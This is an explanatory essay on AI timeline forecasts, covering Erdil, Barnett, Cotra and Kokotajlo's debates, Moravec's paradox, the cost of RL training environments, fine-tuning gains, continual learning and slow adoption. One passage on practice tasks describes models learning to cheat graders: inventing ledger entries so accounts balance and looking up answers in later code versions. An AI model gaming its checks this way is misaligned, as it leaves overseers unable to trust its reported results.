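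A clerk needs coherence over long work to remember, at the end of the month, why a payment went on hold in the first week. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) debated why their forecasts differed by a factor of two or three, and Barnett thought the lack of this coherence was probably the most important thing holding models back. Most jobs depend on history that builds up over months, but the models of early 2025 lost track of even the broad outline of a conversation after a few hours. Erdil agreed that solving this could bring in trillions of dollars a year, but considered it only one of several gaps.

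Robustness matters when a firm gets an email that seems to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details for payment. Kokotajlo was less worried than Cotra about models' failures on such inputs, because AI agents can make some errors as long as they notice and recover from enough of them. An agent can correct a mistyped ledger entry, but money already sent to a fraudster is harder to recover.

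Erdil uses "common sense" to mean something narrower than knowledge of the world, which models have plenty of. Two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models, illustrate the idea. In one, a model has to find a password in a numbered set of files, and opening a file costs $1. The model is also told that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. In the other puzzle, the password is worth $3 and is in one of ten files, chosen at random. Finding it takes five or six attempts on average, at $1 each, so the best choice is not to look. A clerk makes the same judgement when deciding not to spend an afternoon on a $3 discrepancy.

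Erdil said that even reasoning models opened files more or less at random. These tasks are short, so a longer memory wouldn't have helped. Models also failed to act on what they knew. Anthropic's Claude could tell a stuck player how to get through a cave in the video game Pokémon Red, but it spent days stuck there itself. When something unexpected happened, models often concluded that the game was broken. Barnett had seen similar behaviour in an AI agent that went round in circles on a website because it couldn't work out which button led to the next page.

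### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The idea that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with picking out each cat in a photograph, which they could not do as well as people until the 2010s.

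The usual explanation is that evolution had far longer to improve some abilities than others. Animals needed to see, move and pursue goals long before humans had advanced language, which is perhaps 100,000 years old, or chess, which is much more recent. Erdil infers that if people vary widely at something, evolution probably hasn't optimised it, so it should be easier for machines to match. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computation to go from middling club player to world champion, but human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. By contrast, most people can assemble flat-pack furniture, and the best aren't enormously better at it than everyone else.

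For remote work, this suggests that a model will win mathematics competitions before it can do a clerk's whole job. Almost every applicant can change plans when the accounting software fails, so employers rarely test for that. They test skills that vary between people, and people who have those skills tend to be generally competent. Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that this correlation was weaker in AI, since the best model at competitive programming was not the most useful one for everyday coding. They also thought people underestimate how much a job involves. A travel agent, for example, spends most of the week on things other than booking flights.

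Patel objected that long-term planning is a recent ability, since it is much of what separates people from other animals. By this logic, Patel argued, AI should acquire it soon. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that humans mainly gained language and culture, which let them learn from each other much more efficiently than from raw experience.

The paradox has weaknesses as a forecasting tool. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it empirically and that it reflects which problems AI researchers found interesting. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the famous examples are a biased sample. The essay also questions the evolutionary explanation. Even if that explanation is right, it gives only the order in which abilities might be automated, not when.

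Erdil does get a date out of it, through the cost of running AI. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. If the advantage keeps shrinking, AI that does all remote work will at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, all human brains together come to about 10²⁵. Erdil expects a dollar to buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years, so spending $10 trillion a year would buy

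3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³ / (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP per second

This is about ten times the total for human brains, and Erdil treats it as a reasonable default for when AI work becomes more economically important than human work. The threshold seems too strict for remote work, because most people don't have remote jobs.

### Bottlenecks that nobody has found yet

Erdil also argued more broadly in 2023 that it was plausible the compute models left out something important, even if any specific candidate was unlikely to be it. On this view, when AI solves one problem, another that nobody had paid much attention to becomes the obstacle. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to pose questions about what happens when someone moves an object resting on another. Models got much better at answering them, but this didn't transform the economy.

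Another, simpler explanation for models' weaknesses until about 2022 was that their training used less compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Once models passed that level and still lacked ordinary competence, Erdil concluded that their software must be much less efficient than the brain's. More compute might make up for this, but Erdil expected the solution to be a new training method that researchers find along the way, rather than a larger version of the same model.

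Besiroglu gave Patel a rough estimate of how much compute the missing abilities would require. Over about ten years, training compute grew by nine or ten powers of ten, and AI gained roughly three broad abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning in mathematics and code. That is about one ability for every three powers of ten. At that rate, if agency, long-term coherence and full use of images and video are still missing, they would take another nine powers of ten. Besiroglu thought compute might grow by only three or four more before its cost became a sizeable share of world output.

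This calculation depends heavily on what counts as one ability. Patel also pointed out that reasoning took very little extra compute once good language models existed, so agency might too. Besiroglu agreed that it could look easy in hindsight, but said reasoning would have seemed insurmountable in 2015, before a decade of work on everything it relies on.

Erdil and Cotra both thought Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast didn't allow enough for Hofstadter's law, the joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would generally apply it by multiplying the expected wait. Kokotajlo replied that the law describes the planning fallacy, in which people imagine a series of steps and overlook what could go wrong, and that it shouldn't apply to a measured trend. Nobody, Kokotajlo argued, halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in computer chips to allow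 for delays. Kokotajlo had already applied the law to the fastest scenarios. Success by 2025 was easy to picture, so Kokotajlo doubled the wait and got 2027.

Kokotajlo is right about trends, but the trend still has to measure the right thing. Forecasts based on time horizons require a guess about what length of task corresponds to a whole job, and that guess can introduce planning error. Erdil made a similar objection in 2025 and suggested using revenue instead. People earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide from work they could do remotely. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its long-run percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. In the two years to early 2025, though, it had grown linearly, by about $80 billion a year, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years. Erdil expected the actual time to fall between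 these two estimates.

Revenue is a poor guide to technical feasibility because it also depends on adoption. Years could pass between an AI system becoming able to do the clerk's job and its developer earning anything from accounts departments.

### Barnett's case against Erdil

Barnett agreed with many of Erdil's examples but still expected faster progress. In the 2025 discussion, Barnett's median forecast for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was about 35. Barnett mainly argued that critics keep naming things that language models can't do, and models keep learning to do them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models went from little better than guessing to beating human experts within about a year. Barnett expected models to learn to solve problems like Fraser's puzzles within a few years.

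Erdil expected these abilities to take longer, and disputed the idea that models were progressing like a person from toddler to high school student to PhD. He argued that the new puzzles replacing the solved ones were no harder for a person. Barnett thought critics were searching through many tasks to find one that models failed. Erdil replied that the critics were trying to explain a real shortfall, since a person who knew as much as these models would be far more useful.

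Barnett also argued that the missing abilities could be worth much more together than separately. A clerk who is good at arithmetic but can't remember last week is of little use, so adding the last missing ability could have a sudden economic effect. If so, AI's small economic impact so far would be a poor guide to how much was left to do. Erdil accepted this point about extrapolation. But when Barnett suggested that only two or three areas remained, Erdil replied that the previous three had taken a billionfold increase in compute, which Barnett called "a very good point". Erdil thought one more major ability would probably arrive by 2030, but guessed that it wouldn't be agency.

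Both relied on intuition about how many abilities are missing. Barnett's record of solved benchmarks is good evidence that a specific, measurable weakness won't last long, but weaker evidence about abilities that nobody has managed to turn into a benchmark.

### How the predictions have held up

In 2023, Cotra asked Erdil to imagine a system trained on platform and adventure games that could play its first shooting game decently after about an hour. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards Cotra's view. Besiroglu later described a harder test to Patel, in which a system has to play an arbitrary new game through to the end, with no walkthroughs in its training data.

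Kokotajlo also sketched a fast scenario, and each forecaster estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if events reached each stage:

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A larger model that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
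| 3. A better agent that can play some games at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. An agent that keeps learning new tasks and that millions treat as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI doing nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo later judged that events had roughly reached stage 4, a few months behind the scenario. By Erdil's 2023 numbers, AGI by 2027 would still be unlikely at that stage. Erdil's estimate jumped to 95% at stage 5, but Erdil took that stage to mean AI that could run the whole company. If AI automated only the company's research, Erdil might hardly raise the estimate. The recent evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is mostly about research, so someone with Erdil's 2023 views could accept it and still expect ordinary remote jobs to take much longer to automate.

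Some of Erdil's predictions were clearly too slow. In 2023 Erdil thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and leading AI companies might each earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. By March 2025 Erdil said AI had improved at mathematics about twice as fast as expected, and the revenue prediction had also been too pessimistic. Erdil gave more weight to revenue because it is a sign of economic usefulness.

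In a later comment on the dialogue, Erdil cut the median from 40 years to 30, but wrote that long-context coherence and agency had improved only about as fast as expected. AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as Cotra expected on programming tasks that take people a few hours, but there was still no assistant that Cotra would use to book a flight.

By 2026, models had become far more coherent over long work, at least in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year models would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Cotra made forecasts for software engineering in January 2026 and soon found them much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). A model that can complete months of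 programming work is unlikely to have a general inability to stay on track. But this evidence comes from software, which has automatic tests, unlike the clerk's dispute with a supplier.

Progress was less clear on messier work, where transfer, robustness and common sense matter most. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, and describes experiments in which AI managers tried to run a real café and a shop. It calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

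In 2025 Sevilla and Edelman, of Epoch AI, expected AI to be particularly good at mathematics and other fields where answers can be checked. Moravec's paradox also implies that AI will progress faster in mathematics than in ordinary jobs, so even spectacular results in mathematics wouldn't settle the argument about those jobs.

Erdil's dates have moved earlier. The 30-year median in the later comment meant about 2055, while *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025) gave a median of about 20 years, or 2045, with a 30% chance within ten years. The 2025 estimate is for full automation of remote work, a stricter condition than AI being able to do that work. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier, and both predate the progress of 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that every forecaster it tracked who changed dates between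 January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

Barnett had asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way", since someone who keeps revising in the same direction could make the next revision now. Erdil replied that there had been too few revisions to show a bias. The cut from 30 years to 20 weakens that reply a little, because it adds another revision in the same direction.

Erdil also thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of data showing models making plans and carrying out work could be enough to overcome the lack of agency in the models of early 2025. Nobody had that data or knew what it would cost to produce. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu later founded a company, Mechanize, to make some of it. In their announcement, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *You Better Mechanize*, they promise simulated workplaces and training data for "the full automation of the economy".

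## The case that existing models could already do the work with fine-tuning

Mechanize's founders thought that models lacked workplace abilities partly because nobody had trained them on workplaces. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken went further in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a podcast interview from May 2025. They argued that AI could take over most office work even if nobody found a better way of building it. Bricken expected companies to automate white-collar tasks within five years "even if AI progress totally stalls". He said that data on those tasks is fairly easy to collect, and that the tasks are worth so much money that it would be profitable to train a model on each one individually.

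### Three claims about existing AI

People who say that existing AI is enough can mean quite different things:

- Existing models are good enough as they are, and companies only need to build them into products.
- Existing models would be good enough if someone fine-tuned them on each job.
- Existing training methods are good enough, but developers would have to use them in new training runs, on data that nobody has collected yet.

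If existing models are good enough as they are, the accounts clerk's firm only needs its software supplier to connect one to the ledger and the inbox. If they need fine-tuning, someone also has to train one on thousands of old invoices and disputes. If existing models fall short but the training methods are good enough, the firm has to wait for a developer to gather a huge number of recordings of office work and train a new model on them.

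Douglas and Bricken's claim was mainly about methods. Douglas said that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient" to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. When Patel asked what data that would be, Douglas talked about pre-training a model on "every screen in America" and then using reinforcement learning on longer tasks. Almost everyone would see a model trained that way as AI progress, even though it used old methods.

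The claim will probably never be tested in isolation, because AI progress hasn't stalled. If AI automates the clerk's job by May 2030, it will be hard to say whether the methods of 2025 would have been enough.

AM (2022) posed this thought experiment before the interview, in *How much white collar work could be automated using existing ML models?* The post asked users of the forum LessWrong to imagine that progress stopped immediately. Companies could fine-tune GPT-3 and PaLM, a larger model from Google, and buy access to them for a small multiple of what they cost to run. Start-ups would have a few years to build products. AM asked whether this would automate 1%, 10% or 30% of office hours. The question therefore combined the claim about products with the claim about fine-tuning.

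A user called Dagon guessed a few per cent over a few years, arguing that most of the value of office work lies in judgement and in knowing who stands behind it. Kokotajlo thought the limit could be far higher. If a government had paid a million people to predict random internet text all day, GPT-3 would have put them all out of work, since it was probably better at this than any human. Kokotajlo suggested it was mediocre at useful jobs mostly because nobody had trained it on them for "a trillion data points".

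Text prediction is unusually easy to train for, though. The internet supplied the examples, and the right answer for each was the next word in the text. No comparably large dataset shows clerks settling disputes with suppliers, and many of those disputes have no single right answer.

Some people still think existing models only need better products. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* considers what would happen if nobody made another frontier model, and argues that even the best users miss much of what current models can do. This is good evidence that current models have unused abilities, but those abilities might still fall well short of what a whole job requires.

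In 2025 Douglas complained that tax work had no test comparable to those for software. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, has since built something close to one. Its *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a top score of 71.5% on 100 tasks, but the two figures are hard to compare because the number of tasks differs.

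Like the clerk's month-end work, these tasks involve incomplete records, several programs and company-specific rules. Even at 71.5%, someone would have to find and fix the remaining errors. Mercor has a commercial reason to publicise such gaps because it sells what might close them.

### How the training would work

The simplest training data would be recordings of people working. Software would log what a clerk sees on the screen along with every click and keystroke, and a model would learn to predict the next action the way it learned to predict the next word. The model would have something to learn from at every step, but a recording doesn't show whether what the clerk did was a good idea. Recordings are also scarce, and no collection is nearly as large as the internet's supply of text. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, quotes Mechanize comparing this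 shortage to trying to train GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980.

Developers also use graded practice tasks. Each task takes place in an environment, usually a copy of some software plus the actions a model can take in it. Barber and Denain gathered information on this industry from 18 people for Epoch AI. In one of their examples, a model has to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a grader compares the result with a correct table. A version for the clerk might contain a ledger, an inbox and invented suppliers, two of whom have overcharged.

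In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, and training software makes it more likely to repeat whatever the successful attempts had in common. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. With a success rate of p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. So a model has to be slightly competent at a job before it can practise it. Recordings could provide that initial competence, which is why Douglas thought they would change what practice tasks were possible.

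Longer tasks can be easier to grade. Douglas gave the examples of whether a website stays up and whether an agent makes money online. For the clerk, the equivalent might be whether the month's payments all went to the right suppliers. But Patel pointed out that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each score takes more computation. Bricken answered that a model that has mastered the basics can practice the hard parts separately, as people do. Some results also take a fixed amount of time to arrive. Douglas mentioned biology, where cells only grow so fast. Similarly, an unpaid supplier may take time to complain.

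Models also learn to cheat. If the score depends on the accounts balancing, a model might invent an entry that makes them balance. Barber and Denain's interviewees repeatedly said this was the main thing a good task has to prevent. In software tasks, for example, models had looked up the correct answer in later versions of the code. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to make a task secure.

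### What it would cost for one occupation

Douglas called the investment "trivially worthwhile" compared with the salaries at stake. A rough calculation for accounts clerks suggests this is right, as long as a moderate number of tasks is enough. If there are a million clerks and each earns $40,000 a year, their wages total $40 billion a year.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of office software | 50 at $300,000 each | $15 million |
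| Recordings of work | 10,000 clerks, paid $1,000 each | $10 million |
| Practice tasks | 20,000 at $2,000 each | $40 million |
| Training compute | 20,000 tasks at $2,400 each | $48 million |
| Total | | $113 million |

The total is about 0.3% of the annual wage bill, or what these clerks earn in a day. The quantities and the payment for recordings are invented, but the other prices are realistic. Barber and Denain heard of tasks costing $200 to $2,000 and of a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costing about $300,000. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that simpler copies, of websites, cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

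The compute price comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected that within a year each attempt at a task would produce about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts,

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

They assumed that a developer would use each task in five training runs, for a total of $2,400 per task. They also inferred that developers would be foolish to buy cheap tasks, because a bad task wastes expensive compute.

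If the job needed ten times as many tasks, the total would rise to about $900 million, still only 2.3% of a year's wages. If the resulting system took over a quarter of the work and its seller charged a fifth of the wages saved, revenue would be $2 billion a year, before the cost of running the system and checking its output. The spending would be harder to justify for an occupation with only 2,000 workers, whose entire wage bill would be $80 million a year.

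The number of tasks is the weakest assumption. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the same three founders of Mechanize, argue that training on a narrow set of tasks produces brittle skills. They think models will adapt well to new work only after training on thousands of varied environments. To estimate how much practice that involves, they start from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years without a break. That stage of training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Matching the compute used to pre-train a leading model would take about 1,000 times as much, and therefore about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which they round to 10,000.

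If the 20,000 tasks in the table take a clerk four hours each, they add up to only nine years. Reaching 10,000 years would take about 22 million such tasks, which would cost $44 billion at $2,000 each. That is more than all the clerks earn in a year, but about 0.2% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimated people earn worldwide from work they could do remotely. So if good performance depends on very broad practice, it makes little sense to pay for that practice one occupation at a time. One huge training run covering all occupations could still be a bargain, which supports the claim about methods over the claim about fine-tuning.

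Barnett and colleagues suggest getting tasks more cheaply by having models rebuild existing programs from a specification and checking the results against the originals. They doubt that even this would lead to full automation, because a model could become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside software. There is also no original to check against when a model handles something like a supplier dispute.

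Actual spending is far below $44 billion. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Mechanize sells environments to leading AI companies and for now focuses on software engineering. Its investors include Douglas and Patel, who disagree about how much this kind of training can achieve.

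### Gains measured in training compute

Fine-tuning is cheap compared with training a model from scratch, and it can help a lot. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much by converting each improvement into training compute. They covered prompting methods and other techniques as well as fine-tuning. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with C′, then

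compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, maths and dates. The fine-tuning therefore improved results on those tests by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

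| Fine-tuning method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% |
| Answering questions with a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on one test | 0.01% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% |
| Carefully cleaned science and maths text | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% |
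| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.3% |

Most of the methods they studied had a gain above 5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the fast case described earlier, a gain of 20 equals 1.3 years of progress; at fourfold a year, it equals 2.2 years. Fine-tuning a model for the clerk's job might therefore give the firm roughly the performance of a general model from a year or two later, but only on the work in the training data.

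The benefit can be uneven. InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as thousands of times more compute would have, but did nothing for many other language tasks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in individual figures, though they trusted the general pattern. The models studied were also small by current standards. Some of the other methods improved results mostly by using more compute each time the model ran. For example, having a second model pick the best of 100 answers took about 200 times as much compute for each final answer.

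Specialized training can put a model a year or two ahead, but the lead doesn't last. Before GPT-3, developers got the best results by fine-tuning a separate model for each task, and Barnett and colleagues note that GPT-3 often beat those models without being fine-tuned itself. In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and researchers soon found that it was better at several financial tasks, including answering questions about company reports. GPT-4 had taken roughly 100 times as much compute to train, far more than most of the gains in the table could make up for.

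These cases count against spending years on a specialised model, but they don't refute Bricken, because no better general model would arrive if progress stalled. While progress continues, a company can fine-tune the newer model on the data it has already collected, so the data may stay useful longer than the model.

### Whether the gains carry over to other work

A job would be much easier to automate if practice on some of its tasks improved performance on the others. One reason to doubt that this happens is that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models with extra reinforcement learning did better when they had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere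 between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. In another experiment, 1,000 worked examples of reasoning were enough to bring a model's performance close to that of models trained with reinforcement learning.

Making a model more reliable is still useful, because a firm can't make its payments 400 different ways and then pick the correct one. But if the original model never gets a certain kind of dispute right, this sort of training wouldn't teach it to.

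Patel raised the same experiment with Douglas, who replied that it probably used very little reinforcement learning compared with the models' original training. Douglas saw no built-in limit to reinforcement learning, because DeepMind's Go and chess programs had learned to play better than any human from wins and losses alone. Developers have since spent much more on this kind of training, so a limit found with early 2025 models may no longer hold.

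People also disagree about how far training on one skill improves others. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees found that practice on maths transferred less well to other abilities, and demand was shifting towards office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

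Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he compared practice environments to the text used to train early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei said Anthropic wanted its environments to have the same effect as GPT-2's broad training data and wasn't trying to cover every skill. He also reported "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but gave no figures.

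Public results that could settle this for professional work are scarce, partly because developers keep their training data secret. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the start-up Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had found for itself, and that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that the training had not included. If this works more widely, developers could need far fewer handmade tasks. But the test involved operating a computer through typed commands, where software can check most results. The result is weak evidence on whether a model that has practised matching invoices will get better at calming an angry supplier.

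### Patel's objection that jobs require continual learning

Patel disputed Bricken's claim in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, soon after the interview. He expected that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data. He thought models could already do many of the subtasks but lacked continual learning.

The argument came partly from Patel's experience of spending over a hundred hours building tools for the podcast, for example to tidy transcripts and choose clips. Patel rated the results five out of ten. A human editor might start at the same level but would learn what the audience liked, notice small mistakes and improve every month. The model could pick up Patel's preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone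 by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next a longer set of notes.

Fine-tuning doesn't obviously solve this. Patel's editors became very good without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work. Similarly, fine-tuning on a million invoices may give a model more knowledge of invoices than the accounts clerk has, but that knowledge won't include the fact that one supplier changed its billing system last week.

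Douglas and Bricken gave several answers in the interview. Bricken suspected that users often gave models too little background, and thought agents would do better once they could look things up and keep notes. Bricken said that people also need to be shown how to do things, and that someone who has never used Photoshop will probably watch a demonstration. Bricken also expected larger models to learn from fewer examples, since the largest ones still had far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. That may well be true, but it doesn't help if progress has stalled.

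Douglas agreed that there was no evidence of models learning as efficiently as people. Douglas thought models would become "incredible" at whatever Patel wanted if someone built a feedback loop for Patel's podcast, but no product offered this. Feedback from ordinary use is also hard to interpret. Douglas sometimes rejected code that was 90% right and copied the useful part. A system that learned from the rejection would learn the wrong lesson.

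In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi was less sceptical than Patel about many of these points. In Zvi's experience, once someone works out how to get AI to do a task, AI can keep doing it. This is a fair reply for repetitive work, like most of the clerk's invoices, but a weaker one for a job whose details keep changing.

Amodei answered that models already learn well from their context, the text they can take into account at one time, and that with a context of a million tokens they are very good at adapting. If so, the methods of 2025 might be enough, because more training could produce a model that learns a job by reading about it. But a million tokens would hold only two long tasks in full, by Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 500,000 tokens per attempt. After that, an agent has to rely on notes or summaries, which leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes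 undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel later used the argument to criticise the sale of practice environments. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them each program beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not close. This seems too simple, because firms train people before they start and also expect them to keep learning. A model that learns slowly on the job would benefit a lot from starting with the right skills. Amodei's point about generalisation also gives developers a reason to buy environments without trying to cover every program.

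### Continual learning in late 2026

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how much models learn from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has confusing names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The system can explore the database before each answer but scores higher if it explores less, so its score should improve once it has learned how the database works. Halfway through, the names and formats change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

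A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with no memory of earlier problems. Their measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it had been missing, or 25%. The best system gained 25.4%. It was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its earlier work in its context and no special memory software. With a notepad instead of the full history, the same model gained 18.2%. A more elaborate system that kept a playbook of lessons gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run.

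Systems often read too much into the latest problem or failed to reuse what they had learned. In the database task, some held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Still, the gains were clearly above zero, and the models are now several versions old. The experiments also covered only systems that learn through text, so the results don't show how well updating a model's parameters in response to experience would work.

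Some companies already adjust parameters in a slower way. Cursor trained its own model, Composer, for its coding tool. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* argues that other companies should do the same, so that what they know about their work builds up in the model. A business could retrain its model every week or month on corrections from staff, though someone would have to decide which corrections were right. That might be enough for an accounts department, even if it is nothing like the way a person learns.

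A known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with their methods. If he is right, the cure would support the case for continual learning, but it would also weaken the claim that the methods of 2025 were enough, because it would be a new method.

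Patel expects gradual progress on the problem. In December 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, that it would be real progress, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Patel had earlier given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily and quickly as a person does. For a narrower task, doing a small business's taxes from start to finish, Patel's even-odds date was 2028. The tax work requires a week of competent work but no six-month apprenticeship, and the four years between the dates roughly indicate how much difference Patel thinks the apprenticeship makes.

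## The case that adoption takes decades

Patel's even-odds dates of 2028 and 2032 are for what AI will be able to do. A small business could keep paying a person to do its taxes for years after AI can do them. The best-known argument that such delays will last decades is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy slowly because people and organisations had to change how they worked.

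Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Someone could expect AI to be able to do every remote job by 2028 and still agree with them about adoption. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They call slow change the median outcome but give no probabilities, so the forecast is hard to score.

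### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from research to economic change into four stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials that compare people with and without the product | Fitting the product to real uses, unreliability |
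| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The slowest stages account for most of the total time. Suppose the four stages take 2, 2, 6 and 15 years, or 25 years in all. If researchers could invent new methods instantly, the total would still be 23 years.

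In practice the stages overlap. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows improvements to the products. Self-driving car companies had to use real roads to find the rare situations that caused trouble, but they couldn't put many cars on the road until the cars handled those situations well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that people confuse access with use. A developer can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after "thinking" models first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They report in the same essay that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so at least some of the delay came from a menu that few people bothered with, rather than from slow human habits.

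### What would change Narayanan's mind

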